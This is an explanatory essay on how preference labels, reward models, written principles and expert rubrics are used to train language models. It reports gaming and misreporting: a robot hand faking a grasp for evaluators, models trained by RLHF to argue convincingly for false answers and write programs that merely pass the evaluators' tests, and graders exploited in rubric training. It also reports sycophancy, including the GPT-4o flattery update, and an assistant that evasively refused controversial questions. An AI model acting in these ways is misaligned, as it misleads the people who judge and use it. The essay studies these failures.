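3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. Training raises the scores of answers like those that annotators chose and lowers the scores of answers like those they rejected.
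4. The language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

People work only on step 2. After that, the reward model replaces them and can score as many answers as training requires.

Most developers turn comparisons into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the formula predicts how often annotators will choose A:

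P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose draft A thanks the host and declines, and draft B also invents a sick child as an excuse. The reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Because the difference is 1, the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. If the annotator chooses A, the error is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the annotator chooses B, the error is −log 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together by almost three times as much. When annotators choose A in 73% of such pairs, these changes cancel out and the difference stays at 1.

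Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters. The formula also does not distinguish between causes of disagreement. The 27% of votes for draft B could come from careless annotators or from people who consider a white lie polite.

### A backflip and a robot hand

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method on simulated robots and Atari video games before developers applied it to chatbots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true scoring rule. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. In those games, training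 on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer labels generated without errors by a program.

Five thousand labels took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, that came to about $36, or 0.7 cents a label, compared with about $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes in their formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Even a very large difference in score therefore predicts only 95% agreement, so one mistaken label on an obvious pair can't distort the scores much.

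The researchers taught one simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for a backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Evaluators had labelled what they saw on the screen, where this looked like success. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

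The timing of the labels mattered as well. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips gave the reward model little information about the situations that a better player reaches. The team therefore kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved.

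### InstructGPT

Five years later OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the labels used to train it. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI, passed a screening test and worked on three sets of prompts.

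| Training set | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing (the reward model scored the answers) |

Rankings are a cheap way to get comparisons, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. But pairs from the same ranking are not independent. A contractor who misreads the prompt and puts the worst of nine answers first gets eight pairs wrong. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together in training.

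According to the guideline, answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention without rambling. A truthful one doesn't make things up, and a harmless one doesn't insult people or give bad advice in serious matters. One of the guideline's examples resembles the dinner email. When a user asks for a polite reply, the answer shouldn't claim that the user is free next weekend. The contractors could ask the researchers in a shared chat room about cases the guideline didn't settle.

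These aims can conflict. The team told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The developers of the eye-grading model had tuned to one definition and tested against another by accident, but OpenAI did so deliberately because it had postponed the question of when a model should refuse a request. As a result, InstructGPT followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

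A smaller instruction may also have affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. If every pair had a right answer and people made independent mistakes, 72.6% agreement would mean that each contractor chose correctly about 84% of the time, but some pairs, such as two decent emails, may have no right answer. To save money, most comparisons were given to only one contractor each, so the data rarely show which pairs were contested. The reward models' accuracy was close to the contractors' rate of agreement.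 They predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other people.

Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT answers contained information not in that text about half as often as GPT-3 answers (21% compared with 41%).

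The preference figures measure success with the same kind of label used to train the models. On TruthfulQA, a separate test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter version, which had beaten a model over 100 times its size in preference comparisons, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

### Flattery

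Annotators who compare answers may reward qualities that aren't in the guideline. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that crowd workers made for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features.

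It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis a confident tone predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

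A slight preference for agreeable answers in the labels can become a strong tendency in the language model. If labellers prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, six points above chance, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a score that is higher by log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24. The model gets the extra 0.24 every time it agrees with a user, and training to maximise the score doesn't stop once 56% of its answers are agreeable.

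To measure how often flattery scores higher than the truth, the group wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They scored the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. An answer that convincingly agreed with the user outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually outscored the convincing agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

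The flattering answers were unusually polished because another reward model had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers judged each pair and weren't allowed to look anything up. They mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Selecting answers by reward model score had mixed effects on flattery. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the group generated 4,096 mostly flattering answers and kept the one with the highest score. About 75% of the kept answers were still flattering. A scorer that always ranked truthful answers highest would have left about 25%, so for roughly half of these misconceptions a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a flattering one higher. In other tests, choosing the best of 32 answers reduced two kinds of flattery, while two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.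 Some flattery was present before that stage began, so preference labels can't be the only cause.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training for one form of sycophancy, dropping an answer because the user objected. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely did this, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitation of written answers as well as preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that such studies don't ask people whether they perceive the answers as flattery.

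Sharma and colleagues also got the same reward model to select less flattering answers without collecting new labels. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The model had evidently learned something about truthfulness from the original labels, and the request gave that more weight.

### Length and persuasion

Longer answers often look more thorough, so annotators and voters may favour them. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time, its score is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The language model can get the same increase by adding a paragraph to every answer.

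*A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied the link between answer length and score in reward models trained on three public preference datasets. Much of the rise in score during training came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's measured improvement. In one case, with a reward model trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, the language model's answers became longer and worse.

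An editor can spot padding more easily than an answer that has become more convincing without becoming more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The group trained it against two reward models in turn. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, made without a time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers.

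The group then paid 35 experienced readers to judge answers from before and after RLHF on 250 questions. The readers had three minutes per question to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In a second experiment, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

| Training | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
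|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three rows. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance. Poor pay is an unlikely explanation. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so someone who took the full three minutes each time and was always right would have made $60 an hour. The trained model selected evidence from the passage or invented it, and built consistent arguments for false answers.

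The programming result is weaker evidence about hand-made labels, because there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues imitated the evaluators instead. In a pilot study, the students had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were partly wrong and harder to read.

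The correct answers to the passage questions came from three to five people per question, who worked without a time limit. These labels were better but took longer to produce. A team that gives annotators three minutes pays less for each label, but the label records only what looks right to the annotator in that time.

### Ratings from users

Votes on Chatbot Arena and Stack Exchange come from people who use the service, not from paid annotators. A company can train its annotators, check their work and give them a guideline, whereas users vote without one, and only some of them vote at all. When an answer praises an idea or a poem, the voter is often the person who came up with it. Sharma and colleagues expected their crowd workers to be more reliable than users because the workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves.

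OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025. By the 25th, it had released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the failure a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

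The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that changes to the model's memory and newer training data may also have contributed.

A small change in the weight of the thumbs signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 0.1. If the thumbs signal's weight rises to 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.06, and training then favours flattery whenever users ask for that kind of feedback.

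Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery, since it measured whether users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

### Why optimising harder makes small errors larger

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor training target, because training searches for the answers that score highest, including those scored too high by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimised against a smaller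 model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as correct.

At first both scores rose. After a while the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score fell. For the simplest way of optimising, which is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the true score followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes the damage from the smaller model's errors. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β).

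With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 16 answers has a true score of 0.90. The best of 148 reaches the maximum of 1.00. The best of 60,000 has a true score of only 0.66, although the smaller model gives it the highest score of the three. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Purely random errors wouldn't produce the fall in true quality. If a score equals true quality plus an independent random error with a quarter of the variance of quality, then an answer that scores 10 points above average is on average 8 points better. Choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models must have had errors of some other kind.

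The labels contained no mistakes, because the large model's preferred answer always won. The errors arose because the smaller models had to generalise from a limited number of comparisons. More comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiment gave no explicit formula for the effect of dataset size.

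When annotators favour flattery, optimisation magnifies that bias too. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of weight b, the best possible policy multiplies the original model's odds of giving answer A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B) / b). InstructGPT used a weight of 0.02, so the 0.24 bonus for agreeing with the user would raise the odds of an agreeing answer more than 150,000-fold. Real training stops far short of that optimum, but the calculation shows how little the penalty limits a small, consistent bias.

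Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not fix the problem.

### How noisy preference data are

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of wrong labels in several public datasets. The last column below uses the earlier formula for random errors, in which a label with error rate r is worth (1 − 2r)² of a clean label.

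| Dataset | Comparisons | Estimated share wrong | Worth in clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% | 24,400 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% | 111,500 |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% | 15,600 |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% | 700 |

SHP also relies on user ratings, inferring preferences from votes on Reddit. By these figures, its labels are barely better than random, and HelpSteer is more useful than HH-RLHF despite being less than a tenth of the size.

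The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF can't be a rate of random error, though, because even a perfect model could then match only 61% of the labels. Both the 52-billion-parameter reward model and the much simpler one that Sharma's group fitted matched over 70% on the dataset's helpfulness comparisons. If their success rate holds for the whole set, random errors affect at most about 28% of the labels, and the set is then worth at least 62,000 clean comparisons, more than twice as many as HelpSteer. Some of the labels counted as wrong probably reflect consistent tastes that differ from the standard the estimate used.

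A similar doubt applies to a finding from robotics. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand's movements contradicted the task's scoring rule in 60% of cases on one dataset and 55% on another. Carelessness alone would produce at most 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. People may have judged the movements by something the rule doesn't measure, or misread what they saw, as the evaluators of the grasping robot did.

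Experiments that add errors on purpose avoid the question of what counts as wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on distorted ratings from HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer. A systematic shift in the ratings had little effect on average accuracy on one benchmark, which was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without the shift. Random errors lowered accuracy gradually. The small effect of the shift does not contradict the rule that systematic errors do the most damage, because a general shift doesn't favour one kind of answer, such as a flattering one, that the language model could exploit.

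Repairing preference data can mean changing the answers as well as the labels. HH-Golden, one of the datasets used in *PLC-DPO* (2026), keeps the prompts of HH-RLHF but replaces the preferred answers with better ones. This also deals with pairs whose answers were both poor, since even a correct label on such a pair teaches the model to imitate a poor answer. *PLC-DPO* tries to correct doubtful labels during training, and tests this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs.

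Another approach gives some comparisons more weight than others. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) starts with 155,577 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users and has a language model relabel some of them. It then weights the mixture to suit a smaller target set, such as one labelled by experts. In effect, developers use the target set to specify what they want and rely on cheap comparisons for volume.

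### Does a small, careful set beat a large one?

Reducing random errors does not on its own usually justify a much smaller dataset. Suppose careful annotators make mistakes in 5% of comparisons and ordinary ones in 16%, roughly the rate implied by InstructGPT's agreement figure. By the same formula, the careful set would be as useful for training at a little over half the size of the ordinary one. At a tenth of the size, it would be more useful only if more than about 36% of the ordinary labels were wrong. User votes may have that many errors, but trained contractors should make fewer.

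InstructGPT provides some evidence that small datasets can outperform much larger ones. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. Evaluators rated both resulting models below a GPT-3 trained on fewer than 13,000 of the contractors' demonstrations, which are written answers rather than preference labels. The public examples weren't necessarily careless, but they were largely tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification. The small set did better largely because it specified the work OpenAI's customers wanted done, which was mostly writing text or suggesting ideas.

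Training a reward model also requires a minimum number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models of Gao and colleagues did little better than chance, even though every label was correct. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. A set of 1,000 correct comparisons would therefore have been nearly useless for training a reward model from scratch in that experiment, though it could still be used to test one.

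The strongest recent case for large sets comes from a project that also worked to improve label quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) started with 40 million comparisons and curated 26 million of them. People checked some of the labels, and language models guided by their judgements checked the rest. If each comparison took a minute, checking all 26 million by hand would have taken more than 430,000 hours.

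*Skywork-Reward-V2* presents reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks used, and a 1.7-billion model beat the best earlier 70-billion model on average. This comparison shows that better data can make up for a smaller model, but not that fewer labels would have been enough, because the curated set was also very large. The paper reports that its data outperformed every existing preference mixture and that separate tests supported the filtering.

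A small, careful set therefore beats a large one mainly when the large set's labels measure the wrong thing or contain a bias that a model can exploit in training. In those cases more of the same labels won't help. Otherwise a developer does better with a large set and enough careful labels to correct and test it. Krause's team divided the grading of its eye scans in the same way.

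## Written principles and expert rubrics

A preference label records which answer in a single pair was preferred, but not why. If a developer changes its policy on how a chatbot should handle medical questions, the old labels still reflect the old policy, and annotators have to compare answers again. Since 2022, developers have also tried having people write down what makes an answer good and having a language model apply those criteria to each answer, so that the model produces most of the labels.

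### About ten principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They had already trained an assistant on crowd workers' labels, and it often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. The model had learned this from the labels, because the workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests.

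For the new assistant, the team replaced the labels about harm with about ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution. Training works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It usually complies.
2. The developers instruct the model to criticise its own answer under one of the principles, for instance by listing anything unethical or illegal in it. It might write that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy.
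3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault. The developers repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, drawing a principle at random each time.
4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A model then chooses the better one according to a principle, as in a multiple-choice question.
6. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use its scores for reinforcement learning, as they would with human preference labels.

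The choices in step 5 are AI feedback, but crowd workers had written many of the harmful prompts and still supplied all the labels for helpfulness.

Crowd workers judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. However, the instructions for this comparison were to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the workers who labelled the original training data had rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instructions might also have produced a better model, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of AI feedback from the benefit of a clearer specification.

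Developers can also edit a written principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone, and outsiders can read the principles for themselves. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. They also acknowledge that they chose their own principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a wider group of people revise them.

### Human and AI labels compared

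*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model labels directly. The team, at Google, had the large language model PaLM 2 label pairs of answers that people had already compared. They used the probability the model gave to each choice, so a label could be a 60:40 split. Because the model's choice sometimes depended on which answer came first, they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

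They then trained one model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and paid people to rank the answers. The baseline in the table is a model without preference training.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

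None of the differences between human and AI labels in this table was statistically significant. In a third task, evaluators judged 88% of answers to risky prompts harmless when they came from the model trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The labelling model didn't have to be larger than the one in training. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time.

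The team estimated that a label costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $6,000 with a model and $67,000 with people. Both prices date from 2023, and the estimate leaves out several costs, such as writing the labelling prompt and checking the results. That work probably matters little for 100,000 labels but could outweigh the saving for 1,000.

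AI labels don't make up for a poor set of answers. On SHP, the set of comparisons inferred from Reddit votes, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after correcting for answer length. They also tried one way of mixing human and AI labels, which did no better than human labels alone.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". By implication, a labelling model is consistent but may favour the same kind of answer every time, and more labels from it won't correct that. The rule understates human bias, though, since annotators shared strong biases in the dialect labels and in their preference for agreeable answers. The book suggests starting with AI feedback and adding human data as a project grows, and describes sending only the hardest comparisons to people.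 A statistical review with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), cites work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones, which is a version of the weak-label budget.

### The principles that developers publish

Anthropic's first constitution was a list, but the current one, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is an essay on how the company wants its models to behave and why. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, or very roughly 26,000 words.

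Anthropic says it made the change because rules work poorly in situations their authors didn't foresee. It expects a model that has learned the reasons for a rule to generalise better. It keeps a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on giving significant help with a bioweapons attack, because fixed rules are predictable and easy to test. Claude models use the document to produce training data for later versions, including sample conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers. These rankings replace some human preference labels.

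An annotator can't keep a 26,000-word document in mind, but a language model can read all of it before assigning each label. However, labels are harder to check against a document that relies on judgement. For example, under this document, a reply to a user who wants an opinion on a weak poem should be both honest and compassionate. Two readers could understand that correctly and still rank the same pair of replies differently. Anthropic warns that its models' answers might not always match the document.

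OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question, a situation that invites flattery. The update also removed guidance written for older kinds of model.

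A company's published principles are closer to a requirements specification than to a design specification. They describe what the company intends, so users can recognise an unintended answer as a fault. The labels that a model derives from these principles serve as the design specification, and they remain unpublished.

### Three criteria for one medical answer

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for a single prompt. Unlike general principles, it can list the facts that a good answer to that prompt should contain. A language model called the grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

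*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of chemical amount) to correct the whole deficit. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the deficit too quickly can cause complications.

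Suppose a model calculates the 780 correctly and then recommends giving all of it. Three of the rubric's seven criteria would produce these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full amount | 5 | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Not met |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

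score = 5 / (5 + 5 + 4) ≈ 0.36

An answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but omits the formula, scores 9/14, or 0.64. Training compares several attempts at the same question and makes those with above-average scores more likely, so it would favour the second answer over the first. But if all the other attempts scored zero, training would make the dangerous answer more likely.

A developer can show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one mark out of ten, instead of adding up weighted scores for each criterion. This did somewhat better overall than the weighted sum in tests by Gunjal and colleagues. The weighted sum is easier to inspect, because it shows which criterion an answer failed.

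### HealthBench and agreement between doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known set of expert rubrics in medicine. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, nearly ten per conversation. It is mainly a test set for finished models, although researchers have also trained on parts of it.

We can measure a grader model's reliability only as well as the physicians' verdicts allow. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, checks grader models on 52 of the English cases. On a balanced F1 score, which weights met and unmet criteria equally, the models scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians' verdicts, and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. In the Japanese version, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51.

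The graders therefore did only slightly worse than another doctor, but the doctors disagreed on roughly a quarter of the Japanese criteria. A rubric splits the question "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions, many of which still require judgement. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group of 90 physicians with a group of 45 on Chinese medical rubrics. Hard cases often involved broadly plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when a patient should go to an emergency department.

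### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Paying experts to write a rubric for each question would have been expensive, so the team had OpenAI's models write them from existing reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. During training, each model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

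The best rubric method beat training on a simple mark out of ten by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one rubric for all questions did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

In another experiment, the group trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which allowed a comparison with the physicians' own rubrics.

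| What the grader used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first and last rows. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model had derived from good answers. If that result holds elsewhere, a developer could pay experts to write one answer per question and have a model write the criteria.

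Using the full set of criteria helped more than weighting them. In a further test, removing the weights raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the criteria marked "essential" lowered it to 34.9%.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison, so a model that had learned what this particular grader rewards would have scored well on both. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice test, which doesn't have that problem.

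### When the grader is wrong

A year later, another Scale AI group that included several of the same researchers examined this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The group compared possible graders with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. On ordinary medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run, agreed on 92.1%.

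They trained a model with each grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel judged that, by the end of the medical run with the weaker grader, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria the answers hadn't met. As with reward models, training had reinforced answers that the grader overrated. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. Larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker grader in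 the same way.

The most common error, about a third of 53,447 cases, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, one criterion in the bicarbonate rubric asks for the calculation of the 780 mEq followed by the lower, safer dose. An answer that shows the calculation but recommends the full amount meets half of the criterion, and a lenient grader gives it full credit. Splitting the criterion in two should help with this type of error, but it makes the rubric longer. Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

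The panel's members were also models, so they could share some of these faults. They agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other, so the panel is a reasonable but not final reference.

Other studies confirm that a strong model isn't automatically a good grader. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best commercial model agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time on one set of cases, while physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. But no untuned model matched the physicians on all five sets. Claude was the harshest of three graders on one set, where its scores averaged 71% and the physicians' averaged 88%, but it was the most lenient on emergency-room cases. A developer therefore can't correct for a grader's severity by adding a fixed number of points. In a study of five grader models described in *AI Consilium*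 (2026), the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several graders helped little. The paper recommends checking the grader against physicians separately for each criterion, which requires a new set of careful human labels.

Consulting a full panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same stage as the panel's scores, while the weak grader's scores kept rising. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment for the problem by giving a grader known biases and observing when a model in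 training began to exploit them.

### Satisfying the wording

A perfect grader would still reward only what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the model after training with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it.

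On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness. It lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and its overall quality fell by about a point. Its answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones.

The makeup of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a safety warning, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. A physician can easily list five things a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second.

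This evidence is correlational because the group didn't train on a rubric with more penalties to see whether quality recovered. Also, the judges that preferred the original answers were models. Still, HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on things to include, so its score could rise despite the same decline.

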